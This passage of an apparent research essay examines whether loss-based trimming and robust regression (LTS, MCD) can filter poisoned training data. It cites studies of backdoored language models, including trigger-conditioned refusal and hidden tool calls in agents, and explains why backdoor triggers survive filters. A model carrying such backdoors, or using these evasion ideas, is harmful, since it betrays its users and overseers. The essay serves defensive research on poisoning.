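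All of this is consistent with a high breakdown value, which rules out only unlimited error. Berrendero, Mendes and Tyler (2007), in *On the maximum bias functions of MM-estimates and constrained M-estimates of regression*, study the maximum bias function, which gives the largest error that each level of contamination can cause in a very large sample. The breakdown value is the level at which that error becomes infinite.

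A formula for one family of robust methods, which includes Rousseeuw's median-based regression, gives the largest possible error in the slope. For Rousseeuw's method, with normal data in which inputs and noise have a variance of 1, that error is 0.53 with 5 percent contamination, 0.83 with 10 percent, 1.5 with 20 percent, 6.5 with 40 percent and about 95 with 49 percent. A defender who knows only that the method's breakdown value is 50 percent can't tell whether 20 percent poison would cause a negligible error or one larger than the effect being measured.

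The error also does not always grow as the poison moves farther from the clean data. In the next table, 10 percent of the points are poison, the data is unlimited, and the LTS estimate of the mean keeps 80 percent of the points. The true mean is 0, and the clean group and the poisoned group each have a standard deviation of 1.

| Mean of the poison | Error of the ordinary mean | Error of LTS |
|---|---|---|
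| 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.08 |
| 2 | 0.20 | 0.06 |
| 3 | 0.30 | 0.02 |
| 4 | 0.40 | 0.002 |

Poison does the most damage at an intermediate distance from the clean data. Very near poison does little harm because it hardly differs from clean data, and LTS discards distant poison.

The second row also shows that an estimate can be accurate even when most of the poisoned examples can't be identified. The estimate's error is 0.08, which would be acceptable for many purposes. But a defender who knew both distributions and ε exactly, and flagged every example more likely to be poisoned than clean, would flag only residuals above 2.7. Only 4.5 percent of the poisoned examples have residuals that large.

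In *A Parametric Framework for the Comparison of Methods of Very Robust Regression*, Riani, Atkinson and Perrotta (2014) compared how five regression methods perform as outliers approach the main data. They generated 100 good points around a line and a cloud of 30 outliers, then moved the cloud's centre in steps through the centre of the good points and out the other side. The outliers made up only 23 percent of the data, and all five methods were designed to withstand up to 50 percent contamination.

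The methods had no bias when the cloud of outliers was far away, but when the two centres coincided, all five underestimated the slope on average, and LTS was among the most biased. No method detected the outliers then, because the outliers had shifted the fit so much that none of them looked unusual. Torti, Perrotta and colleagues (2012) write in *Benchmark testing of algorithms for very robust regression* that the resistance to 50 percent outliers holds only if the two groups are far enough apart.

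In the experiment of Riani and colleagues, the usual second fit, which restores some of the trimmed points, reduced the variance of LTS but generally increased its bias. As the cloud of outliers moved away again, the second fit still restored some of them.

A defender could try to catch nearby outliers by lowering the threshold for flagging a point, but false alarms are already a problem in small samples. Riani and colleagues set their tests to flag at least one point in only 1 percent of clean samples. With 100 points and six coefficients, LTS and two of the other methods flagged at least one point in 13 to 25 percent of clean samples, and with 11 coefficients they did so in 36 to 81 percent.

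Their work began with the kind of international trade data that analysts check for false prices, which people declare to evade taxes and launder money. The 180 transactions come from two firms, each with its own line relating value to quantity. The lines merge for small transactions, where separating the firms is probably impossible, and diverge for large ones. LTS found the lower line, while LTS with a second fit gave a line more between the two. Only the forward search, which starts with a few points and adds others as long as they fit, flagged many outliers. Whether a filter can separate the firms therefore depends on the size of the transactions, which a single contamination fraction doesn't show.

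### Survivors that do little harm

Supporters of trimming can reply that poison close to the true model doesn't need to be found. In regression there is a good argument for this. Take a line through the origin, fitted to 740 clean points with inputs of standard deviation 1 and 60 poisoned points that all have the same input x. If the clean points alone would give the correct slope, the poison changes the slope by

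60 · x · r / 740,

where r is the residual of the poisoned points under the final fit. If x is 1 and r is 0.5, the change is 0.04. A retained point with a small residual and an ordinary input has little pull, and even 60 of them acting together don't have much. But if x is 20, the same residual allows a change of 0.81, because the poison has tilted the line towards itself.

The danger in that second case comes from measuring the residual against a line the poison has already moved. Suppose instead that the poisoned points lie 0.5 above the true line. The change in the slope is then

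60 · x · 0.5 / (740 + 60x²).

This is never more than about 0.07, whatever x is. A point with an extreme x has a large influence on the fit, but if it is close to the true line, it mostly moves the fit towards the truth. So with a single slope, poison that fits the true model can't do much damage.

The formula also requires the clean data to vary along that input. The 740 in the denominator is the sum of the squared clean inputs, which constrains the slope. Without that variation, the sum would be zero and nothing would constrain the slope.

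### Why good performance on clean data does not exclude a backdoor

A trigger is an input of that kind. Suppose a dataset has 2,250 clean examples and 250 poisoned ones, and one input records whether the trigger is present, with a value of 0 for every clean example and 1 for every poisoned one. The poisoned outputs are 3 units too high on average, and the noise in both groups has a standard deviation of 1.

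A linear model fitted to all the data gives the trigger a coefficient of about 3 and predicts clean inputs as well as it would have without the attack. Its residuals have the same distribution on poisoned examples as on clean ones. The two densities at zero are therefore equal, so under the strictest selection the data kept are still 10 percent poison, as they would be in a random draw.

A better search for the trimmed minimum doesn't help, because even exact LTS selects the backdoored model. With h = 2,000, the sum of the smallest squared residuals is about 875 when the trigger's coefficient is 3 and about 1,175 when it is 0. The breakdown guarantee doesn't apply, because it requires the clean points to determine every coefficient, and here they don't determine the trigger's.

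If the defender had the true model, which ignores the trigger, the third row of the first table would apply. Keeping the 2,000 lowest-loss examples would leave about 19 of the 250 poisoned ones, the mildest ones. Refitting to the kept examples would give the trigger a coefficient of about 1.1 instead of 3, so the backdoor would be much weaker but still there.

Even one surviving example is enough to set the trigger's coefficient if nothing else restrains it, but training usually does restrain it a little. With a penalty of λ times the squared coefficient added to the sum of squared errors, k poisoned examples give the trigger a coefficient of 3k/(k + λ), which does not depend on the number of clean examples. Language models are far more complicated, but this result resembles Souly and colleagues' finding that the number of poisoned documents mattered, not their share of the training text.

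The same point holds more generally in the theory of backdoors. In *Demystifying Poisoning Backdoor Attacks from a Statistical Perspective*, Wang, Kundu and colleagues (2023) define an attack as successful only if the poisoned model does about as well on clean inputs as a clean model would, and gives the attacker's answer about as reliably when the trigger is present. They show that the most effective trigger shifts inputs in the direction where clean data thin out fastest. If clean inputs don't vary in some direction, an arbitrarily small trigger in that direction can work.

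Manoj and Blum (2021), in *Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning*, prove within their framework that a backdoor is possible exactly when the learning problem has spare capacity, meaning room to memorise something extra without making errors on ordinary data. They also show that, under certain assumptions, filtering out a backdoor is equivalent to learning a classifier that resists it, so a defender shouldn't expect filtering to be easier. In *A Geometric Approach to Problems in Optimization and Data Science* (2025), which uses the same notion of capacity, a capacity of k lets an attacker plant k backdoors at once.

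*Generalization Bound and New Algorithm for Clean-Label Backdoor Attack* (2024) bounds a network's error on clean data by a multiple of its error on the poisoned training data, plus a term that shrinks as the dataset grows. If a tenth of the examples in the attacked class are poisoned, the multiple is 4.2. The bound is therefore lowest for a network that fits the poisoned training set perfectly, including the backdoor trigger.

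The earlier guarantees have the same gap. The certified limits of Steinhardt and colleagues, for example, apply to average loss on ordinary test data. If the trigger appears in one ordinary input in a million, failing on every triggered input raises a model's error rate by at most 0.0001 percentage points. No realistic bound on average error is tight enough to rule that out. A bound would have to cover triggered inputs explicitly, so the defender would need some idea of which triggers to consider.

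### An experiment on real poison

Nobody knows how often real poison lies in the bulk. Researchers made nearly all the poison in the studies described so far, so it reflects the attacks they had in mind. Collecting poison caught in the wild would not solve the problem, because people mostly catch what looks odd. Such a collection would make poison seem further from clean data than it is.

The experiment needs poison that researchers can identify by its origin rather than its appearance. The roughly 40,000 Pravda pages that DFRLab found in Common Crawl would be a good start, since researchers can identify them by their web addresses. Researchers could match each page with an ordinary news page of the same language, date, length and subject, then train two language models, one on a collection without any Pravda pages and the other on the same collection with half of them added. They would then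 measure both models' losses on the remaining Pravda pages and their matches, which neither model had trained on. They would also measure the second model's losses on the Pravda pages it had trained on and on matching news pages from its training set.

The main result would be the share of Pravda pages with losses as low as those of the lowest tenth of the matched pages. If that share is 10 percent under the first model, the two groups overlap completely at the low end and no stricter cut-off will help. If it is 0.1 percent, a poisoned page is a hundred times less likely than a clean one to have a loss that low, and a strict filter could reduce 10 percent poison to about 0.1 percent. There are enough pages to distinguish these cases easily, though near-copies should count as one page.

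Comparing the models would show why a filter fails. If the first model separates the groups and the second doesn't, the poison is distorting the fit, and a better way of fitting is worth looking for. If the first model can't separate them, a better fit won't make ranking by loss work.

Propaganda pages have no known trigger, and the people who wrote them probably weren't thinking about loss filters. A second part of the experiment should therefore pay outside teams to plant backdoors, telling only half of them about the filter. The researchers would retrain on the data the filter kept and measure the harm directly, because accuracy on clean data would not be enough. *Incompatibility Clustering as a Defense Against Backdoor Poisoning Attacks* (2021) uses a suitable measure called the targeted misclassification rate, the share of test examples that the model classifies correctly without the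 trigger and wrongly with it. If the filter kept many poisoned examples but this rate stayed near zero, supporters of trimming would be right that those examples are mostly harmless.

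## How pure a small selected set must be

Supporters and critics of trimming also disagree about how useful a nearly clean selection is. A defender who only wants a good fit can tolerate a few poisoned examples that lie close to the true model. But those examples are often unacceptable if the selection will serve as the clean reference set for another defence, because the other defence treats every example in the set as normal data.

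### What a few poisoned examples do to a defence

Zeng and colleagues tested five defences that need a reference set, first with a clean set and then with a partly poisoned one. Frequency Detector detects poisoned images, MNTD detects backdoored models, Neural Cleanse and I-BAU remove backdoors, and MW-Net trains on data with wrong labels. All figures except those in the last column are percentages.

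| Defence | What the figures measure | Guessing or no defence | Clean set | Contaminated set | Poison in the set |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequency Detector | Poisoned images caught | 50 | 99.95 | 3.11 | 1 of 100 |
| MNTD | Chance of ranking a backdoored model above a clean one | 50 | 99.92 | 62.78 | 10 of 1,000 |
| Neural Cleanse | Attack success after repair | 97.4 | 18.83 | 62.67 | 30 of 1,000 |
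| I-BAU | Attack success after repair | 97.4 | 12.58 | 81.82 | 8 of 1,000 |
| MW-Net | Test accuracy | 69.99 | 91.18 | 81.84 | 20 of 100 |

One bad image made the detector far worse than a coin toss. Presumably the image taught it that the trigger was normal.

Neural Cleanse and I-BAU both paste a trigger onto some of the reference images, keep the correct labels and train the model further to remove the link between the trigger and the attacker's class. I-BAU pastes the trigger onto fewer images than Neural Cleanse does. Zeng and colleagues think this is why fewer poisoned images, which reinforce the link, can outweigh the correctly labelled ones.

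MW-Net tolerates much more contamination than Frequency Detector, which needs a set without a single mistake. In MW-Net's test, a fifth of the labels were wrong in both the training data and the contaminated reference set, so the reference set was no purer than a random draw. MW-Net still recovered more than half of the accuracy that it would have recovered with a clean set. A defender facing random label errors may therefore not need a selection method.

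### From a poisoning rate to a clean set

If each selected example is poisoned with probability r, independently of the others, the formula for random draws still applies, and a set of k examples is entirely clean with probability (1 − r)^k. For a 95 percent chance of a clean set, r can be at most about 0.05/k, which is 0.05 percent for 100 examples and 0.005 percent for 1,000.

| Poison among selected examples | Chance of any poison in 100 | Chance of any poison in 1,000 | Chance of 8 or more in 1,000 |
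|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 63% | over 99.9% | 78% |
| 0.4% | 33% | 98% | 5% |
| 0.1% | 10% | 63% | about 0.001% |
| 0.05% | 5% | 39% | below 0.001% |
| 0.005% | 0.5% | 5% | below 0.001% |

The last column is relevant to I-BAU, which failed at eight but might also fail at a smaller number. If a single bad example can ruin a defence, a larger reference set is riskier than a small one, so the defender should select no more examples than the defence needs.

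A poison rate of 0.05 percent is hard to reach by ranking. If 10 percent of the data is poisoned, even the strictest selection reaches that rate only if poisoned residuals are at most about 1/216 as dense near zero as clean ones. In the earlier example, where poisoned residuals were centred three standard deviations from zero, the lowest achievable poison rate was 0.12 percent. At that rate, about one in eight sets of 100 examples would still contain poison.

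These figures assume that examples are poisoned independently, but an attack usually makes its examples alike, so a ranking that selects one tends to select others. Suppose a selection of 100 consists of ten groups of ten near-copies, and each group has a 1 percent chance of being poisoned. The average rate is still 1 percent, but the set is clean 90 percent of the time instead of 37 percent. When it isn't clean, it contains at least ten poisoned examples.

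The 0.05 percent target keeps the chance that a set of 100 examples contains any poison to at most 5 percent, however the examples depend on each other. That chance can't exceed the average number of poisoned examples in a set, which is 100 × 0.0005, or 0.05.

Dependence is a bigger problem when verifying the rate. To be 95 percent confident that a method's rate is below 0.05 percent, a tester needs about 6,000 independent selections with none poisoned. If the examples come in groups of ten, 6,000 of them provide only as much evidence as 600 independent ones. Each of Meta-Sift's perfect scores against single-class attacks is based on only 300 relevant images. Even if the three runs were independent, a method with a true rate of 1 percent would get such a score about one time in 20.

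A defender could tolerate a higher poison rate by running the other defence with several separate reference sets and taking the majority result. With five sets of 100, at least three are clean 95 percent of the time if the poison rate is 0.21 percent, about four times what a single set allows. This again assumes independence. If the ranking favours a particular kind of poison, that poison could get into all five sets.

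### Checking the selection by hand

A hundred examples are few enough for people to inspect, and inspection works well against some attacks. Zeng and colleagues tested human inspectors on 16 sets of 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, each set containing 10 percent poison from a different attack. Three inspectors, one from each of three labelling companies, checked each set, and none of the 48 inspectors saw more than one set. They decided whether each image was clean and correctly labelled.

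On average, they rejected 9.13 percent of the clean images. The last column of the table combines that figure with the share of poison they missed.

| What the attacker changed | Attacks | Poison missed | Poison among approved images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label only | 1 | 8.3% | 1.0% |
| Image and label | 10 | 10.8% | 1.3% |
| Image only | 5 | over 86% | about 9.5% |

So even inspectors who catch 92 percent of flipped labels approve a set in which 1 percent of the labels are still flipped, and 100 images drawn from it would have a 63 percent chance of including at least one. A second inspector would reduce the 1 percent to about 0.09 percent if the two made their mistakes independently. But they would probably make many of the same mistakes, because CIFAR-10 images are only 32 pixels wide and an ambiguous one is likely to confuse everyone. Zeng and colleagues used no other dataset and leave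 open whether people do better with sharper images.

Against attacks that change only the image, even three independent inspectors would leave more than 8 percent poison. Ranking by loss is also weakest against these attacks, because both ranking and inspection work best when the label contradicts the image. Inspecting the lowest-loss examples by hand therefore adds little protection against these attacks.

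### When the whole dataset is small

With a small dataset, the fit behind the ranking is unreliable. One well-known problem is that LTS and the MCD estimate spread from the h points that fit best, which are also the least spread out. For one normally distributed variable, the middle half of a very large sample has only about a seventh of the full variance, so statisticians multiply the estimate by a consistency factor of about 7.

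That factor is exact only for very large samples. In a small sample, the search compares many sets of h points, and by chance the tightest is usually too tight. Pison, Van Aelst and Willems (2002), in *Small sample corrections for LTS and MCD*, showed that LTS and MCD remain biased in small samples even after applying that factor. They used simulations to build formulas for a further correction for any sample size and number of variables.

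An error in the overall scale multiplies every distance by the same number, so it doesn't change the ranking. A clinic that wants the 20 best-fitting of its 60 records gets the same 20 whether or not it corrects the scale. But the error changes how many records exceed a cut-off, which matters to a defender who wants to find the poisoned records or who restores trimmed points for a second fit.

Even with both corrections, false alarms are common. In *Controlling the size of multivariate outlier tests with the MCD estimator*, Cerioli, Riani and Atkinson (2009) simulated 50,000 clean datasets for each combination of sample size and number of variables. The table gives their results for ten variables. The test in the "records" columns should flag 1 percent of records. The "datasets" columns use a stricter cut-off, which should flag at least one record in 1 percent of datasets.

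| Records | Standard cut-off: records flagged | Standard cut-off: datasets with a flag | Adjusted cut-off: records flagged | Adjusted cut-off: datasets with a flag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 26.6% | 99.7% | 3.1% | 8.2% |
| 100 | 13.1% | 88.8% | 1.6% | 5.0% |
| 200 | 5.3% | 48.9% | 1.0% | 2.3% |
| 500 | 2.2% | 11.4% | 0.9% | 1.0% |

Hubert and colleagues' guideline is at least five records per variable. A sample of 50 records with ten variables meets it, yet the standard test flagged more than a quarter of the clean records. Cerioli and colleagues explain that the small-sample correction fixes the average distance, whereas false alarms depend on the largest distances. The adjusted cut-off from Hardin and Rocke's earlier work does much better. Cerioli and colleagues then developed their own correction for the largest distances, and they consider it reliable for samples not much smaller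 than 50.

The clinic with 60 records and 12 measurements is close to that limit. With 12 variables, the standard test flagged 28 percent of clean records in samples of 50 and 20 percent in samples of 75. At those rates, the clinic would flag 11 to 15 of its 54 genuine records, about twice as many as the 6 forged ones.

The clinic's ranking would also be noisy. The smallest h the MCD allows is (n + v + 1)/2, rounded down, where v is the number of variables. For the clinic that is 36, so the method must estimate 12 means and 78 variances and covariances from 36 records. The highest possible breakdown value also falls, from about 50 percent to 40 percent. With four measurements instead of 12, the clinic would estimate only 4 means and 10 variances and covariances, but it would miss any forgery that shows only in the other eight.

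### Choosing h without knowing how much poison there is

The clinic has six forged records, so any h up to 54 leaves room to exclude them all, and any higher h forces at least one into the fit. But the clinic doesn't know how many records are forged. The software guide *MCD estimators* prefers the lowest allowed h for outlier detection, here 36, while the usual choice of 0.75n gives 45. As in the eight-point example, setting h too low is usually a less serious mistake than setting it too high, especially for someone who wants only a small clean set.

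The share of poison within a class may also be much larger than ε. Suppose an attacker poisons 5 percent of CIFAR-10, or 2,500 images, and labels them all "dog". With about 5,000 genuine dogs, a third of the images with that label are poisoned. A defender who fits each class separately with h at 75 percent of the class would have to include some poisoned images, even though the same setting would leave a wide margin for the dataset as a whole. At 10 percent poison, about half the class would be poisoned and no h would be safe.

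A handful of observations is too few for fitting a model with several variables by trimming, but it can be enough for estimating a single quantity. *Robust estimation in very small samples* (2002) considers experiments with three to eight repeated measurements. It finds that a robust estimate of the central value needs at least three measurements, and one of the spread at least four.

The median of the readings 5.1, 5.3 and 50 is 5.3, and no change to the third reading can move it outside the range from 5.1 to 5.3. Spread is harder to estimate robustly because an estimate can fail by falling to zero as well as by growing without limit. A common robust measure of spread is the median distance from the median. If an attacker changes the 50 to 5.3, this measure falls to zero, and the uncorrupted reading of 5.1 is then infinitely far from the median in units of the spread.

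Some methods lose their protection at these sizes. The Hodges–Lehmann estimator, which takes the median of the averages of pairs, is robust in larger samples but equals the ordinary mean when there are four readings. With four readings, the two middle pair averages are always those of the two outer readings and the two inner ones, so the median weights all four equally. No estimator can help if two of three readings are false and agree.

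### How few surviving examples do harm

A defender who trains on the filtered data, without using it as a reference set, needs to know how much poison the model can tolerate. Thebaud, Joshi and colleagues (2023) studied this in *Clustering Unsupervised Representations as Defense Against Poisoning Attacks on Speech Commands Classification*, using 85,511 short recordings of spoken words. The attacker adds a quiet clap to 5,407 recordings of miscellaneous words and labels them "left". When test recordings of miscellaneous words contain the clap, a model trained without a defence classifies 99.75 percent of them as "left".

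Removing 99 percent of that poison leaves 54 recordings. When Thebaud and colleagues varied how many poisoned recordings remained, a few dozen were enough to make the attack's success rate rise sharply. Accuracy on the test recordings stayed at about 94.7 percent throughout, so measuring it would not have revealed the attack. Across ten different choices of which 54 to leave, the success rate had a standard deviation of 5.8 percentage points.

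Their own filter groups recordings by sound, without using the labels, and removes those whose label is in the minority within their group. The next table shows how it did against five versions of the attack.

| Trigger and target word | Poison removed | Recordings left | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whistle, "left" | 99.82% | about 10 | 1.23% |
| Clap, "on" | 99.80% | about 11 | 7.60% |
| Clap, "left" | 99.72% | about 15 | 0.25% |
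| Music, "left" | 98.61% | about 75 | 20.83% |
| Bark, "left" | 97.56% | about 132 | 22.06% |

Attacks that left more poison behind were generally more successful, but not always. Eleven surviving poisoned examples caused some harm when the target was "on", while 15 caused none when it was "left", where the result was 0.25 percent, the same as with a perfect filter. Trimming within the label "left" would have been a poor alternative, because the poison outnumbers the 3,577 genuine recordings with that label.

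Souly and colleagues found that 250 poisoned documents were enough to backdoor language models of every size they tested. They saw the same pattern in fine-tuning. When they trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger was present, increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples had little effect on how many poisoned examples the attack needed.

Theory offers a partial explanation. *Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?* (2026) analyses a single artificial neuron, with and without the ability to learn its own features. If the poisoned share of the training data falls by a factor of 10,000, an attacker needs a trigger 100 times as strong when the neuron can't learn features, but only ten times as strong when it can. Diluting the poison therefore protects a feature-learning neuron much less.

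However, 250 documents is not a universal threshold. The backdoor in that result only made the model produce gibberish, and Souly and colleagues leave open whether more complicated behaviour needs more examples. *SilentCall* (2026), which plants hidden tool calls in a language-model agent, also found that the number of poisoned examples mattered rather than their share of the data, but no backdoor took hold with fewer than 750. Further training on clean text slowly weakened one of Souly and colleagues' backdoors, and they did not test whether any survive realistic safety training.

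How much poison an attack needs also depends on the data and the target. *Strategic Sample Selection for Improved Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks in Text Classification* (2025) reports an attack that succeeded almost every time on film reviews with 1 to 2 percent poison. On hate-speech data, the same attack never succeeded at 0.5 percent and succeeded only about 60 percent of the time at 10 percent.

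*Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?* (2025) found similar variation within one dataset. It tested 900 attacks, each meant to get a particular picture of a plane misclassified, and ran each one eight times with 1 percent of the training data poisoned. The average success rate was 79 percent, but 59 percent of the attacks succeeded in every trial and 17 percent in fewer than 40 percent of trials. The number of poisoned examples that can safely survive selection may therefore depend on which picture is targeted.

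For some kinds of harm the share does matter. The hidden preferences that Draganov and colleagues planted without a trigger depended on the percentage of poisoned examples. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, measured how poison affects a language model's general quality, with no backdoor involved. The increase in perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts clean text, was roughly

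C · ε^a,

where C and a depend on the model and how long it has trained.

They prove that a is normally 2 if the training objective changes smoothly with ε. Removing 90 percent of the poison would then remove 99 percent of the damage. But the exponents in their models weren't whole numbers, and their theory for data with many extreme values allows exponents below 1. With a = 0.5, removing 99 percent of the poison would still leave a tenth of the damage.

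A team worried about general quality can therefore judge a filter by the percentage of poisoned examples it removes, but a team worried about backdoors needs to estimate how many remain. That is harder because the team doesn't know how many there were to begin with.

### Checks that need no clean data

Without any verified examples, a defender can still test whether a selection is stable. The simplest check is to repeat the selection from different random starts and count how many examples the runs share.

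Zhao and Wressnegger (2026), in *Anti-Backdoor Coreset Selection via Cumulative Entropy*, show why one run isn't enough. They poisoned 5 percent of CIFAR-10 with a trigger that blends into the whole image, then kept the images the network was most uncertain about. Like Anti-Backdoor Learning, this method treats easily learned images as suspect. When they measured uncertainty at a single point in training, the selection was occasionally almost clean but more often held a lot of poison. Adding up the scores over many passes through the data made the selection much more stable.

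But stable selections weren't always pure. The accumulated scores left almost no poison when Zhao and Wressnegger measured uncertainty by entropy, which uses all the predicted probabilities, but still left a lot when the measure used only the highest probability. Both methods gave consistent selections, so a defender couldn't have told from consistency alone which one to trust.

The defender can also check the fit by varying h. In the eight-point example, exact LTS gives a slope of −0.22 at h = 8 and −0.23 at h = 7, then 1 at h = 6 and h = 5. The jump shows that two groups of points fit different lines and that the smaller group has about two members, so the defender learns roughly how much data to distrust without knowing ε in advance. But the jump doesn't show that the smaller group is poisoned. The sky survey would have produced a similar jump when the fit stopped including the galaxies.

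The absence of a jump is even less informative. In the earlier regression with 250 triggered examples, exact LTS selects the backdoored model at every h, because a trigger coefficient near 3 shrinks the poisoned residuals without changing the clean ones. The coefficients barely change from one h to the next, and all the random starts that find the best fit give the same coefficients.

To test for that kind of failure, the defender could add, say, 500 poisoned examples with a trigger it has invented, run the full selection and count how many survive. If 50 do, the filter is too weak against that trigger, and the defender can find this out before training on the selected data. Even if none survive, a real attacker may have chosen a trigger that gives its examples a much lower loss, and those examples could still pass the filter.
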